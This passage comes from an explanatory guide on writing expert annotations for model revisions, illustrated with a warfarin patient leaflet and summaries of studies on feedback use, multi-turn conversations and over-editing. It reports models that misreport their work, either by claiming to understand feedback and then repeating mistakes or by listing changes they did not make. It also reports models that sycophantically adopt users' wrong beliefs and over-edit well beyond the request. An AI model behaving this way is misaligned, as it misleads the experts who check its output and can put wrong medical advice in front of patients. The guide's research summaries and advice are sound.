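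The expert's comments did far better than the novice's, but only the simulated expert was given the answer. The comparison therefore shows the value of knowing what a correct result looks like, rather than the value of professional training. A specialist who has never seen a good warfarin leaflet might write comments closer to the novice's. The models are also old, and newer ones probably need less help to interpret a test result.

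### Instructions and questions

A directive comment tells the model what to change, such as "Add the clinic's phone number." A Socratic comment asks a question meant to lead the model to the fault, such as "How would a patient reach the clinic?" Teachers often prefer questions because students learn by answering them, but a pharmacist annotating a patient leaflet only needs the leaflet to be correct.

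Yen and colleagues used both instructions and questions with critics that had the rubric, but gave each style to different models. Opus and GPT-5.2 each wrote their own instructions and repaired 76% to 77% of the failed criteria. GPT-5.2 wrote questions for the other three models, which repaired 70% to 75%. The small difference could come from the models, the critics or the style.

Three models received questions both from critics who had the rubric and from critics who lacked it, so the two kinds of critic can be compared. When the critic lacked the rubric, these models repaired 31% to 44% of the failed criteria. Questions can evidently work well when the person asking knows what the answer should be.

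Annotations written as questions can let the model miss the point. In one task, an assistant that coached women in strength training had to refuse a request from a user on a men's netball team, and the rubric required it to give the user's gender as the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused, but gave the netball team as the reason. GPT-5.2's questions led to four new versions of the refusal, and none of them mentioned the user's gender as the reason. The instruction "Say that the programme is only for women" would have left the model less to infer, although nobody tried it on this task. When the expert already knows the correction, an instruction is safer than a question.

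### Reasons and exact wording

More explanation does not always help. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) had seven fairly small models translate parliamentary sentences and revise their translations once using comments from a model. A second model rewrote each comment in a short and a detailed version, and was told to keep the same score, main issue and recommendation. The short version left out qualifications and supporting detail.

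Short comments did better than detailed ones in all 42 combinations of model and translation direction. On an automatic quality scale, translations averaged 83.46 before revision, 83.30 after revision with short comments and 80.67 after revision with detailed comments, so the advantage of short comments was mostly that they avoided harm. On a smaller sample, a second attempt with no comments raised the score by 0.39 points. Translations revised with comments rewritten in a neutral tone scored 83.50, against 81.78 for a positive tone and 81.69 for a negative one, but the rewriting sometimes changed the severity of negative comments, so the effect of tone is uncertain.

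The critics were small models without a reference translation, and some of their criticisms were probably wrong. Explaining a bad criticism in detail could easily do more damage than stating it briefly. The result supports cutting praise and hedging from an annotation, but it gives little reason to cut the standard or the correct dose.

An annotation should include a reason when it would help the model apply the correction elsewhere. For example, "Ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding" could lead the model to check the advice on similar painkillers. Annotations should give exact wording for doses, legal statements and anything else that must not vary. For ordinary prose, stating the required content lets the model fit the new sentence to the surrounding text. The pharmacist may prefer to make simple changes directly in the draft. These recommendations come from practice, since none of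 these experiments compares giving a reason with supplying the wording.

### Priority and what must stay

Labels such as "must fix", "should fix" and "optional" show the model which comment to prioritize when there isn't room to address both, and show the pharmacist which changes to check first. Upwork's rubrics graded criteria in a similar way to help reviewers score the work, but this did not test whether labels improve revisions. If every comment is labeled "must fix", the label doesn't distinguish between them, so it makes sense to keep it for errors that could harm a patient or make the leaflet unusable.

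The evidence that models need to know what to preserve is stronger. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 842 revisions from four of their benchmarks. It judged that 44% met every request in the feedback, 34% met some and 22% met none. Many that met every request still failed the task because they violated a criterion that the previous draft had met. GPT-5.2, reviewing a podcast against 18 requirements, reduced its failures from four to one by its fourth attempt. Its fifth attempt fixed the remaining failure but violated a different requirement.

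An annotation can mark good passages as well as bad ones. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people marked the passages they liked and disliked in a model's answer and explained why. The model then rewrote only the disliked passages. The purpose was to create training data, so the training's success does not show that marking good passages protects them during an ordinary revision. Still, the pharmacist can easily write "Keep all five signs of bleeding and the storage instructions." That is more useful than "Change nothing else", which could stop the model from adjusting a nearby sentence that the correction has made false.

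### How many comments to send

The pharmacist should usually send all the important comments together. Chen and colleagues found that research agents met more requirements when the feedback covered more of the unmet ones, and that several comments at once did less damage than a single comment. Their feedback was simulated, and they did not have to handle two experts contradicting each other.

Weaker models can struggle when given more feedback at once. In ConvCodeWorld, Qwen1.5-32B solved 75.9% of problems with expert comments alone but only 57.1% when it also received full test results. The test results didn't add requests, so the drop is more a reason to avoid clutter than to limit the number of annotations.

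No experiment supports a fixed maximum number of comments per set. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) gives one reason a maximum is hard to find: each added requirement leaves fewer versions of the text that can satisfy all the others. Ten spelling corrections may be easier to carry out than two comments, one asking for more detail and the other for a shorter leaflet. Before sending a set, the pharmacist should check that one draft could satisfy every comment. Keeping each annotation to one fault also makes it easier to see which changes the model made.

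### Vague and mistaken comments

Repeated requests to "improve" a draft can make it worse. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, tested four models on ideas, code and difficult mathematics over 11 rounds of automatic prompts. Llama-3.1-8B's final drafts were correct on about 82% of the mathematics problems when each prompt asked it to explain every step in more detail, compared with about 34% when the prompts asked it to "improve" the solution and 44% when they asked it to "make it better".

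Specific prompts didn't help when they asked for the wrong thing. When told to try another method, Llama got at most 22% of its answers right. In coding, Claude Sonnet 4 started with 90% of its answers correct in the runs that asked for faster code, but the stronger models' success rates often fell close to zero by the fourth draft. The models saw only their previous draft and the new prompt, not the original task, which probably made these declines worse.

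A challenge that adds no information can still prompt a model to find its own mistake. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a model may correct itself if it has room to reason in writing before it answers, but otherwise the challenge is more likely to make it abandon a right answer. The pharmacist should therefore avoid writing "Are you sure?" beside a sentence that is already correct.

Mistaken comments are dangerous because the model may follow them. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that a user's incorrect belief led all three models tested to give matching wrong answers. Reasoning did not reliably prevent this. With it switched on, 56.1% of Qwen's initially uncertain answers and 39.8% of Doubao's changed to the user's wrong answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that some strong models,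 including DeepSeek V3.2, became highly vulnerable to a wrong suggestion when it came with a plausible justification written by a model. A model may therefore be more likely to follow a wrong annotation if it is well argued.

The pharmacist also cannot rely on the model to object clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models respond to users' factual errors in ambiguous and ineffective ways. If the pharmacist is unsure of a dose or an interaction, they should check it against a reliable reference before sending the comment. The annotation can then name that reference to help the next reviewer check the dose or interaction too.

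### When two experts disagree

A second expert may catch an error in the first one's comments, but sending both sets unedited leaves the model to resolve any conflicts. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a paper on peer review, suggests a way to resolve them first. It groups comments by topic, checks each group for a conflict and uses the meta-review, a senior reviewer's overall assessment, to decide which opinion to keep. It then removes the other opinion and any duplicates.

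Some disagreements disappear once the experts add missing information. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025) prompts a model to identify the concept behind a conflict, explain it, restate the opinion and check whether the conflict remains. Suppose the pharmacist writes "Tell patients not to take aspirin" and a cardiologist writes "Some of my patients must take aspirin." The pharmacist means aspirin bought as a painkiller, and the cardiologist means aspirin prescribed for the heart. One annotation can cover both: "Tell patients not to take aspirin unless a doctor has prescribed it."

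Other disagreements need a decision from the person responsible for approving the leaflet, such as when the pharmacist wants a full list of interacting medicines and a nurse wants the leaflet to fit on one page. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) grades how intense a disagreement is and identifies the contradictory statements, which could help that person deal with the serious conflicts first. All of this work concerns reviews of scientific papers, so whether to apply it to leaflets is a matter of judgement. The model should receive only the agreed instruction, while the experts keep a record of the disagreement.

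### Three comments rewritten

The pharmacist's first notes on the warfarin leaflet might look like those on the left. The versions on the right give the model enough detail to revise the leaflet.

| First note | Usable annotation |
|---|---|
| "Are we happy with the painkiller advice?" | "Must fix. Under 'Other medicines', the draft says 'You can take ibuprofen for pain.' Ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding with warfarin. Replace the sentence with: 'Do not take ibuprofen unless your doctor has told you to. Ask a pharmacist before taking any painkiller.'" |
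| "The food section isn't right." | "Must fix. Under 'Food', the draft says 'Stop eating green vegetables.' Patients should eat about the same amount each week, because sudden changes in vitamin K affect how warfarin works. Correct this wherever the leaflet mentions diet. Keep the advice on alcohol." |
| "Say more about blood tests." | "Must fix. After 'How to take your tablets', say how often patients need blood tests. Our clinic tests new patients twice a week for two weeks, then writes each test date in their record book. Use no more than two sentences." |

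In the painkiller note, the expert asks for an opinion, so a model could reply that the advice looks fine. The revised note quotes the dangerous sentence and supplies a replacement, because small changes in wording could alter the medical advice. It also gives the reason for the change, so that the model might notice if another section recommends a similar drug.

The food note shows that something is wrong but not what, so the model might remove the whole section or make the warning stronger. The rewritten annotation gives the correct standard and explains it, but leaves the wording to the model because several phrasings would be safe. It applies the correction to every mention of diet, but not to the neighbouring advice on alcohol.

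A sentence saying that blood tests are important would satisfy the third note without helping any patient. The draft lacks the clinic's own schedule, which the model has no access to, so the annotation provides it. The annotation also specifies where the new text belongs and limits its length, since "say more" could easily produce a page about blood clotting.

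## Giving the annotations back to the model

The refinement prompt has to state who the leaflet is for, which facts to rely on and how much the model may change. Without this information, even good annotations can lead to a poor draft. The pharmacist also has to choose between continuing the same chat, which keeps every old draft in the model's context, and starting a new one.

### What the refinement prompt should contain

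The prompt begins with the task and the audience, even if the model has seen both before. The complete current draft follows, including any corrections the pharmacist has made by hand, and then the source material. For the leaflet, this is the hospital's warfarin protocol, which supplies facts such as the clinic's phone number and lets the model check comments against it.

The annotations follow as a numbered list, so that the model can report on each one. The prompt then specifies what the model must preserve and how much it may rewrite, which are separate instructions. "Keep all five signs of bleeding" protects the content but lets the model reword it, while "copy this section word for word" protects the wording too. The final instruction is to explain how each annotation was handled.

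In *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items*, Haas, Rinderknecht and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in a project on penile cancer. They used language models to help compare five clinical guidelines and recent research, and to prepare 62 statements for a Delphi survey, in which experts vote on statements over several rounds. Four specialists first rated whether each statement was suitable. When a statement failed, a model received the statement with its area of care, the complete source document, a table showing how all five guidelines treated the issue, and the specialists' criticism.

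The table could have led the model to write a compromise that no guideline recommended. The prompt therefore required it to stay faithful to the original source rather than seek agreement, and to keep the clinical meaning unless a reviewer had found a real mismatch with that source. The model also had to report how it had addressed the criticism, whether the clinical meaning had changed and whether the source supported the revision. The research team approved the new wording before the specialists rated it again.

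Only one of the 62 statements needed revision. Two specialists had found it unclear, and it passed on the second rating. One success without a comparison does not test the method, but the model's written account of its changes is still worth copying because it shows the pharmacist where to look first. However, the model can report a change that it did not make.

### A complete prompt for the leaflet

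The pharmacist's prompt for draft 0 might read as follows, with the two documents pasted in at the end.

> Revise the leaflet below for adults who are starting warfarin at our hospital. They will read it at home. Write any new text in words an 11-year-old would know. Take medical facts only from my comments and the hospital protocol.
>
> Comments:
>
> 1. Must fix. Under "Missed doses", replace the advice to take two tablets with: "If you miss a dose, take it as soon as you remember on the same day. If you remember the next day, skip it. Never take a double dose."
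> 2. Must fix. Under "Other medicines", replace "You can take ibuprofen for pain" with: "Do not take ibuprofen unless your doctor has told you to. Ask a pharmacist before taking any painkiller."
> 3. Must fix. Under "Food", "Stop eating green vegetables" is wrong. Tell patients to eat about the same amount each week. Correct this wherever the leaflet mentions diet.
> 4. Must fix. After "How to take your tablets", say that patients need blood tests twice a week for two weeks, then on the dates in their record book. Use no more than two sentences.
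> 5. Should fix. At the end, add the clinic's phone number from the protocol.
>
> Keep all five signs of bleeding, the storage instructions and the advice on alcohol.
>
> Change only the passages named in the comments and any sentence that a correction makes false. Copy everything else word for word. If a comment contradicts the protocol, leave that passage alone and explain the conflict.
>
> Return the whole leaflet. Below it, list comments 1 to 5, quote the new wording for each, and say whether you made the change in full, in part or not at all. List any other sentence you changed, with the reason.
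>
> [Leaflet, draft 0]
>
> [Hospital warfarin protocol]

The instruction about conflicts gives the model a set place to report a mistaken comment instead of following it.

A model that follows the strict limit on rewriting will copy all unannotated text word for word, including the three faults it contains in draft 0. The pharmacist could ask the model to list other faults without correcting them, then decide which ones to include in the next round.

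### Four ways to deliver the comments

The same comments can reach the model in several ways, which differ in what the model reads and how much it writes.

| Method | What the model reads | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| New message in the same chat | The task and all earlier drafts and comments | The whole leaflet |
| Fresh session | The task, the latest draft and the current comments | The whole leaflet |
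| Request for edits to marked passages | The latest draft, with the passages marked | Replacements for those passages |
| Direct editing by the expert | The draft as the expert corrected it | Nothing, or the text after the correction |

A chat message takes the least effort and suits a request such as "put the urgent warnings first", where the pharmacist knows what to change but not the exact wording. But the model rewrites the whole leaflet, so the pharmacist has to reread it all. A fresh session has the same drawback but leaves out the old drafts. In the first round the two methods are nearly the same, because only one draft exists.

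If the model returns only replacements for marked passages, the rest of the leaflet cannot change. That works for the ibuprofen sentence, but not for the advice on vegetables, which may appear in several places. Some systems also have the model plan its edits first or have a separate model make the revision, mainly to limit damage to the rest of the text.

Direct editing is the most reliable way to get an exact dose into the text, because the pharmacist types the correction instead of relying on the model to interpret an annotation.

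### In-place feedback

Choi and colleagues tested a version of direct editing that they call in-place feedback. The expert corrects the mistake in the model's answer and deletes whatever depended on it. The model then continues from the corrected text, as if it had written the correction itself.

They compared this with ordinary chat feedback on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and other specialist subjects, coding and logic puzzles. The revising models were Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with shorter runs on Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. All the feedback was simulated. On the logic puzzles, a program listed up to four wrong entries with the correct values. On the other benchmarks, GPT-5-mini wrote the comments, each with a suggested fix. It also made the expert's edits by locating the faulty sentence, rewriting it and deleting the text that depended on it.

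In-place feedback did better for every model on every benchmark. It also used less text, because the model did not rewrite the part before the correction and its input did not grow with each round. The advantage held when the feedback identified an error without giving the correction.

Choi and colleagues then separated two possible reasons for the gain by adding an intermediate condition, in which the model received the same edited answer, but as a chat message with all the old drafts still in view. The table gives the cumulative percentage of problems solved by the end of the run, based on the best draft up to that point.

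| Benchmark and model | Draft 0 | Chat feedback | Edited answer sent in chat | In-place feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics, Qwen | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Hard mathematics, Gemma 4B | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| Graduate science, Qwen | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Graduate science, Gemma 4B | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

On the science questions, most of the gain came from editing the correction into the answer, which added 24.6 points for Gemma. Continuing from a clean context added only 1.6. In mathematics the clean context mattered more, adding 7 points for Qwen, while editing the answer added nothing.

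Part of the editing gain may come from who made the correction. In ordinary chat, a small model had to work out the correction from a comment, while in the other two conditions GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, wrote it. Having a pharmacist type the right dose offers the same advantage, but it relies on the pharmacist's knowledge and takes their time.

The logic puzzles allowed a closer look at each round, because every entry in the grid is either right or wrong. Choi and colleagues measured three things:

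- Retention is the share of correct entries that stay correct, which is 1 minus the break rate.
- Acceptance is the incorporation rate for the entries named in the feedback.
- Further correction is the share of wrong entries not named in the feedback that the next draft corrects anyway. For draft 1 of the leaflet, that would be 1 out of 3.

With chat feedback, retention stayed above 90% and rose over the rounds for Gemma and Llama, while acceptance and further correction declined. Acceptance fell most sharply between the fifth and ninth rounds, and further correction eventually dropped below 10%. In long chats, then, the models mostly repeated what they had already written, whether it was right or wrong. In-place feedback produced more further correction in every round and higher acceptance in the later rounds, though models still sometimes overwrote a correction when they returned to the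 same part of the puzzle.

### What people preferred

Choi and colleagues also tested the method with 15 people who had each written at least one paper in English. For each participant, Gemma-3-27B summarised part of a paper they knew well, and they improved the summary using chat messages, in-place edits or any mix of the two. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and the order of the methods varied. Participants rated their satisfaction with the summary, their fatigue, and how well the model accepted feedback, preserved correct content and extended corrections.

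Participants rated in-place editing above chat on all five questions, and a mixture of the two highest on each. The gap between editing and chat was widest on fatigue. In interviews, participants complained that chat feedback changed passages they had not mentioned and undid edits they had already accepted. They still found chat useful when they could not word an improvement themselves. Many reorganised the summary through chat first and then polished details by hand.

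This is useful evidence because real people with relevant knowledge gave the feedback. But there were only 15 participants, they knew which method they were using, and they rated it by impression rather than against a rubric. The benchmark tests used only small or medium-sized open models, and the automatic editor made an appropriate edit only 40.6% of the time in one mathematics test and 53.9% on the logic puzzles. Choi and colleagues suggest that a human expert would edit better and produce larger gains, which is plausible but untested on those benchmarks.

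In-place feedback also suits a chain of reasoning better than a leaflet. If step 2 of a calculation is wrong, everything after it probably needs rewriting. In a leaflet, the storage instructions are probably fine even if the missed-dose advice is wrong, and having the model rewrite them could introduce errors for no benefit. Most commercial services also do not let a model continue from edited text. For most leaflets, it is more practical for the expert to correct short, definite errors by hand and send the draft back with comments on the rest.

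### When old drafts cause trouble

The case for leaving out old drafts is partly based on experiments with long conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. For a word problem about making snowballs, the first message asked how long it would take, and later messages gave the rate of production, the number needed and the rate of melting. They tested 15 models on six tasks, including coding, mathematics and summaries.

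Models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instruction in parts over a conversation than when they received it all at once, even though a conversation ended successfully as soon as any answer was right. Most of the loss was in reliability, as the models' best runs were 16% worse but the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early and keep relying on that answer after the user had supplied them.

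Two further tests are relevant to the choice between continuing an old chat and starting a new one. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on four of the tasks when it received all the pieces as a list in a single message. When it received them one by one, it scored 59.1%, or 76.6% if a final message in the same chat restated them all. The final message contained the same requirements in the 90.9% and 76.6% conditions, so the earlier exchanges evidently lowered the score.

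The problem is milder for the pharmacist, because the first prompt can contain nearly all the requirements. Laban and Hayashi found no such decline in translation, where each message added sentences that the model could translate separately. A comment that corrects one sentence resembles that task, but one that changes the audience or the overall length affects the whole leaflet and is more likely to leave traces of the old version.

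Newer models still do worse when users spread a task over several messages, though not on every task. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (July 2026), Tack, Laban and Neville had simulated users reveal details, revise them and switch tasks over as many as seven messages. GPT 5.5's score for the final answer fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on grade-school mathematics, but only from 86% to 80% on software repairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the repairs fell from 86% to 84%. On *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark for building websites over several messages, GPT-4o did better that way than with one combined prompt, while Qwen3-Coder-480B did worse.

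*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reused 414 of the split instructions with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The average score for the final answer fell from 91.7% when the instruction came in one message to 55.4% when it was split across several. Coding was again an exception for some models, and Luna's coding score fell only from 96% to 93%.

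They also tested what happens when a user proposes a change and then rejects it. Although the task stayed the same, the average score fell by another 8.1 points. About 60% of the new errors contained the rejected proposal. Rejecting a proposal within a single message also lowered scores, by 7.5 points. If the pharmacist withdraws a comment, deleting it from the prompt is therefore safer than leaving it in with an "ignore this" note.

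Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that models misread what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do the task. A training result in *Found in Conversation* (2026) fits that view. Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained small models to behave in a long conversation as they would with a single complete prompt, and the models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-prompt performance.

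### When old drafts help

Choi and colleagues tested the effect of removing the history on the logic puzzles by regenerating each new answer with only the problem, the latest answer and the latest feedback. The full history helped models keep correct entries, and the benefit grew with each round. But in later rounds, Gemma and Llama made fewer further corrections with the history than without it. The history's effect on how much feedback models accepted varied. Llama, for example, accepted more feedback with the history in early rounds and less in later ones.

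A fresh start does not reliably produce more successful final drafts either. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models up to eight rounds to make short texts meet rules on length and wording, with a program reporting every remaining violation. In failed runs, the models often reproduced an earlier draft exactly. Removing the earlier dialogue while keeping the current draft and feedback changed how often models escaped this repetition, but did not reliably help them meet all the rules in the end. The strongest models had little room to improve, with GPT-5.6 Sol meeting all the rules within eight rounds in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. Word counts are far easier to check than medical advice, so these results do not mean that the same models would almost always produce an acceptable leaflet.

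In ordinary conversations, much of the history seems unnecessary. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models answer messages from real chats with different amounts of history, and GPT-5 compared the answers. Keeping only the last exchange, or replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary, often worked as well as keeping everything. An AI classifier flagged about 14% of GPT-5.2's answers as contaminated by material from old replies. In one example, a user asked for a different method of analysis, and the model carried over a setting from the previous method.

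More than a third of the messages in those chats made sense without any history, but comments on a leaflet rarely do. A model can't follow "Make the second warning shorter" without seeing the draft. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) shows that omitting a model's earlier messages can fail badly when they contain the only record of needed information. On a customer-service test where those messages held the results of diagnostic checks, three models succeeded 68% to 79% of the time with the full history and never succeeded without their own messages.

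### Why a summary is not enough

Summaries, a compromise between keeping everything and starting again, lowered success in several of the tests by Yen and colleagues. They can also preserve old mistakes. In the *Agentic Context Management* experiments, a model wrote faithful summaries of conversations about 107 database tasks. GPT-5.4-mini solved 56.1% of the tasks with the full history and between 47.7% and 53.3% with the summaries. In 340 summaries, the summariser never flagged an error by the assistant, so the errors passed into the new context.

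Another method scored much higher, at 75.7%. A separate model read only the user's messages and listed the requirements that still applied. It then checked the assistant's earlier work against that list, and the assistant started again with the list and the work that had passed. On the customer-service test, however, using the full history still worked best.

The separate model had to write its list without seeing the assistant's answers. When it could see them, accuracy in a smaller test fell from 80% to 40% in mathematics and from 53% to 11% in coding, and telling it to rely only on the user's requirements did not restore accuracy to the earlier levels. This casts doubt on a tip from Laban and Hayashi, who suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said when a conversation goes wrong, then taking its reply to a new chat. The model would write that list with its old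 answers in view. The pharmacist can compile a more reliable list in a few minutes from the original instructions and numbered comments already on hand.

For most leaflets, it is probably best to start a fresh session for each round from the second onward and give the model the full latest draft, the requirements still in force and the new comments. None of these experiments tested this approach on patient leaflets, so the recommendation combines results from different tasks. The pharmacist should also keep every old draft. Draft 1 of the warfarin leaflet lost its storage instructions, and a model given only draft 1 cannot restore them unless the pharmacist pastes the passage from draft 0 into the prompt.

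## Comments that are ignored, half-followed or over-corrected

The pharmacist can use the model's list of changes to see where to look in the new draft, but has to judge each change by reading the leaflet itself. A model may do less or much more than a comment requires, and it may carry out a mistaken comment perfectly.

### Checking each comment

For each annotation, the pharmacist compares the old and new passages side by side, ideally with a tool that highlights the differences. One comment can contain several requests, such as a fact, its position in the text and a maximum length, so the pharmacist checks each one separately. The pharmacist then looks for the same kind of change elsewhere in the leaflet, where nobody asked for it. Each comment has one of four results.

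| Result | Annotation | New draft |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | "Under 'How warfarin works', cut the explanation to two sentences." | The section still has six sentences, with a few words changed. |
| Partly done | "Say that patients need blood tests twice a week for two weeks, then on the dates in their record book." | "You will need regular blood tests." |
| Done as meant | "Replace the advice to take two tablets after a missed dose with the wording below." | The new wording appears, and the rest of the section is the same. |
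| Overdone | "Under 'Other medicines', add one sentence telling patients not to take St John's wort." | The sentence appears, but every section now ends with a warning to consult a doctor, even the one on storage. |

Over-correction is easy to miss because the revised draft contains the requested sentence, so the comment counts as a success in the incorporation rate. But a patient who reads nine warnings may overlook the one about St John's wort or become too frightened to take the tablets.

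If the model ignored a comment, the pharmacist can supply the exact wording or type the correction directly. If the model followed only part of it, the next comment should name only the missing part. If the model over-corrected, the safest fix is to paste the old sections back and keep the one new sentence, because asking the model to "tone down the warnings" could remove some that patients need.

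Word counts allow a more exact version of this check, which compares the change requested with the change made. In Jiang, Liu and colleagues' experiments with automatic feedback, models had to lengthen or shorten a text by a set number of words. A model asked to cut 20 words has ignored the request if it cuts none, half-followed it if it cuts 8, and over-corrected if it cuts 35.

The models handled requests to change length differently. Qwen3-32B could cut too much when asked to shorten a text and add too little when asked to lengthen it. Qwen3-30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged when asked for anything between cutting 10 words and adding 20. Gemma 2 9B stayed fairly close to the requested change in both directions. Each model's pattern also held on a second set of texts, so the pharmacist could learn from a few trial comments which mistakes to expect from a particular model.

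### Feedback Friction

Models often ignore comments. In a count by Yen and colleagues, 22% of revisions met none of the requests. Vague comments explain some of these failures, but models also fail to act on very good feedback. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions in *Feedback Friction*. After a model attempted a problem, a feedback generator with access to a nearly complete correct answer wrote a comment aimed at the mistake. The model then tried again, for up to ten iterations, and stopped once it was right. The scores therefore reflect the best draft so far, and all the feedback was simulated.

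The models were Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The problems included competition mathematics, graduate-level science, trivia and long multiplication. The Llama models did better with a written critique than with a verdict alone, and better still when a stronger model wrote the critique. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it could have reached by using all the feedback.

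To find out why, the team had another model, o4-mini, sort the problems that Claude had not solved after ten iterations. Two people checked samples of its decisions and agreed with 96% of them. The table gives the percentage of unsolved problems in which Claude had failed to use sound feedback.

| Problems | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 64.6 | 62.8 |
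| GPQA (graduate science) | 100.0 | 85.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.4 | 71.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Wrong or unclear feedback caused most of the other failures and accounted for 25% to 31% of the unsolved problems on MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA. Even a critic that had the correct answer wrote some bad comments. The percentages cover only the problems still unsolved at the end, which may have been very few. For example, 85.7% could mean six failures out of seven.

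Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested several explanations for why models resist feedback. To see whether models resist more on familiar subjects, they compared Llama 3.3's accuracy with the number of Wikipedia page views for the people and things in each question, and found no consistent pattern. Models were not noticeably more resistant on problems that needed more reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so a shared set of hard questions was not the cause either.

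Confidence did predict resistance. The team had a model answer each question 50 times and grouped the responses that gave the same final answer. They then calculated the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

Here P(Cᵢ) is the probability of group i. H is 0 if all 50 answers agree, and it rises as the answers become more varied. Feedback corrected almost none of the initially wrong answers when H was low, but between 40% and 80% of them when H was high. This does not prove that confidence causes the resistance, because a question that always gets the same wrong answer may be harder in other ways. Still, if a false statement appears in every version of the leaflet, a second round of comments is probably not worth trying, and the pharmacist should correct the statement by hand.

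The models' assurances did not reliably show whether they would correct a mistake. When asked whether they understood the feedback, they answered yes more than 95% of the time, and they were even more likely to answer that they would update their view, but many then repeated the mistake.

The team tried two remedies on the Llama 4 models. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, did little by itself. Results improved when the model also generated 25 answers at each step and the program discarded any final answer the model had given before, but neither model reached 80% on the AIME problems within ten iterations. Discarding old answers is safe only when they are certainly wrong. If the pharmacist's comment were mistaken, it would rule out the correct sentence.

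### Resistance in newer models

Later tests use different tasks, so they cannot show exactly how much has changed. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that feedback and extra attempts helped GPT-5-Thinking solve up to 68% of a set of planning puzzles. But with one of the three prompting styles, its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when the researchers simply prompted it again from its saved progress.

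By September 2026, the strongest models almost always satisfied precise comments on simple rules. In experiments by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had near-perfect scores, but other current models failed more often. Within eight rounds, Qwen3.7 Plus met the length requirements in 43.0% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash met the rules on which words to use and where in 54.8%. In each of the three kinds of task, at least 78% of the failed runs included an exact copy of an earlier draft.

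Whether comments were followed depended more on the model revising the draft than on the draft itself. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B revised the same drafts, all written by Qwen, Llama met the length requirements 84.6% of the time and Qwen 15.8%. If a model repeatedly fails to follow clear comments, it makes sense to try another model before rewriting the comments again.

### One comment applied to the whole text

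When a model does too much, it may have treated a comment on one passage as a reason to rewrite the text around it. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured this in computer code, where it is possible to know the smallest repair in advance. They took 400 working Python functions and planted one or two small faults in each, so the smallest repair was to reverse them. Their measure of over-editing is

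excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

where C is the faulty code, M the model's repair and G the smallest repair. The distance d is roughly the share of words and symbols that differ between two versions, so an excess of 0.2 means that the model changed about a fifth more of the code than it needed to.

To fix a fault that needed a change to only one line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, many of them checks for problems not mentioned in the task. Both this version and the one-line repair passed all the tests. As in the leaflet with a warning in every section, each addition looks prudent, but together they make the correction hard to find. In a sample of 100 working repairs with a large excess of changed lines, human reviewers judged that about 82% of those they could classify contained unnecessary edits.

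When Zhu and colleagues added the instruction "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5's excess at its high reasoning setting fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Neither more reasoning nor a larger model reliably solved the problem. The researchers did not point to the faulty line, so a precise annotation might have reduced the excess further.

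The results for prose are less encouraging. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays on self-driving cars, each with comments from a human expert. The students had revised their own essays in 2021, and GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same drafts using the same comments. According to an automatic measure, the models changed the essays' meaning much more than the students did, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits or only grammar corrections.

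One grammar edit changed "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's argument. Some of the larger shifts may have come from conflicting instructions, because the expert comments also covered evidence and reasoning. But no comment could justify that reversal, and a similar error in a medical leaflet could be dangerous.

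Models may also revise a text towards what they would have written themselves. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) had models revise first attempts by people and by other models on three tasks. The revisions tended to help when the first attempt was weaker than the reviser's own work, and to do harm when it was as good or better. Human revisers did not make the results worse on average, whether a person or a model had made the first attempt. In the leaflet, the sentences that the pharmacist has already perfected by hand are therefore most at risk.

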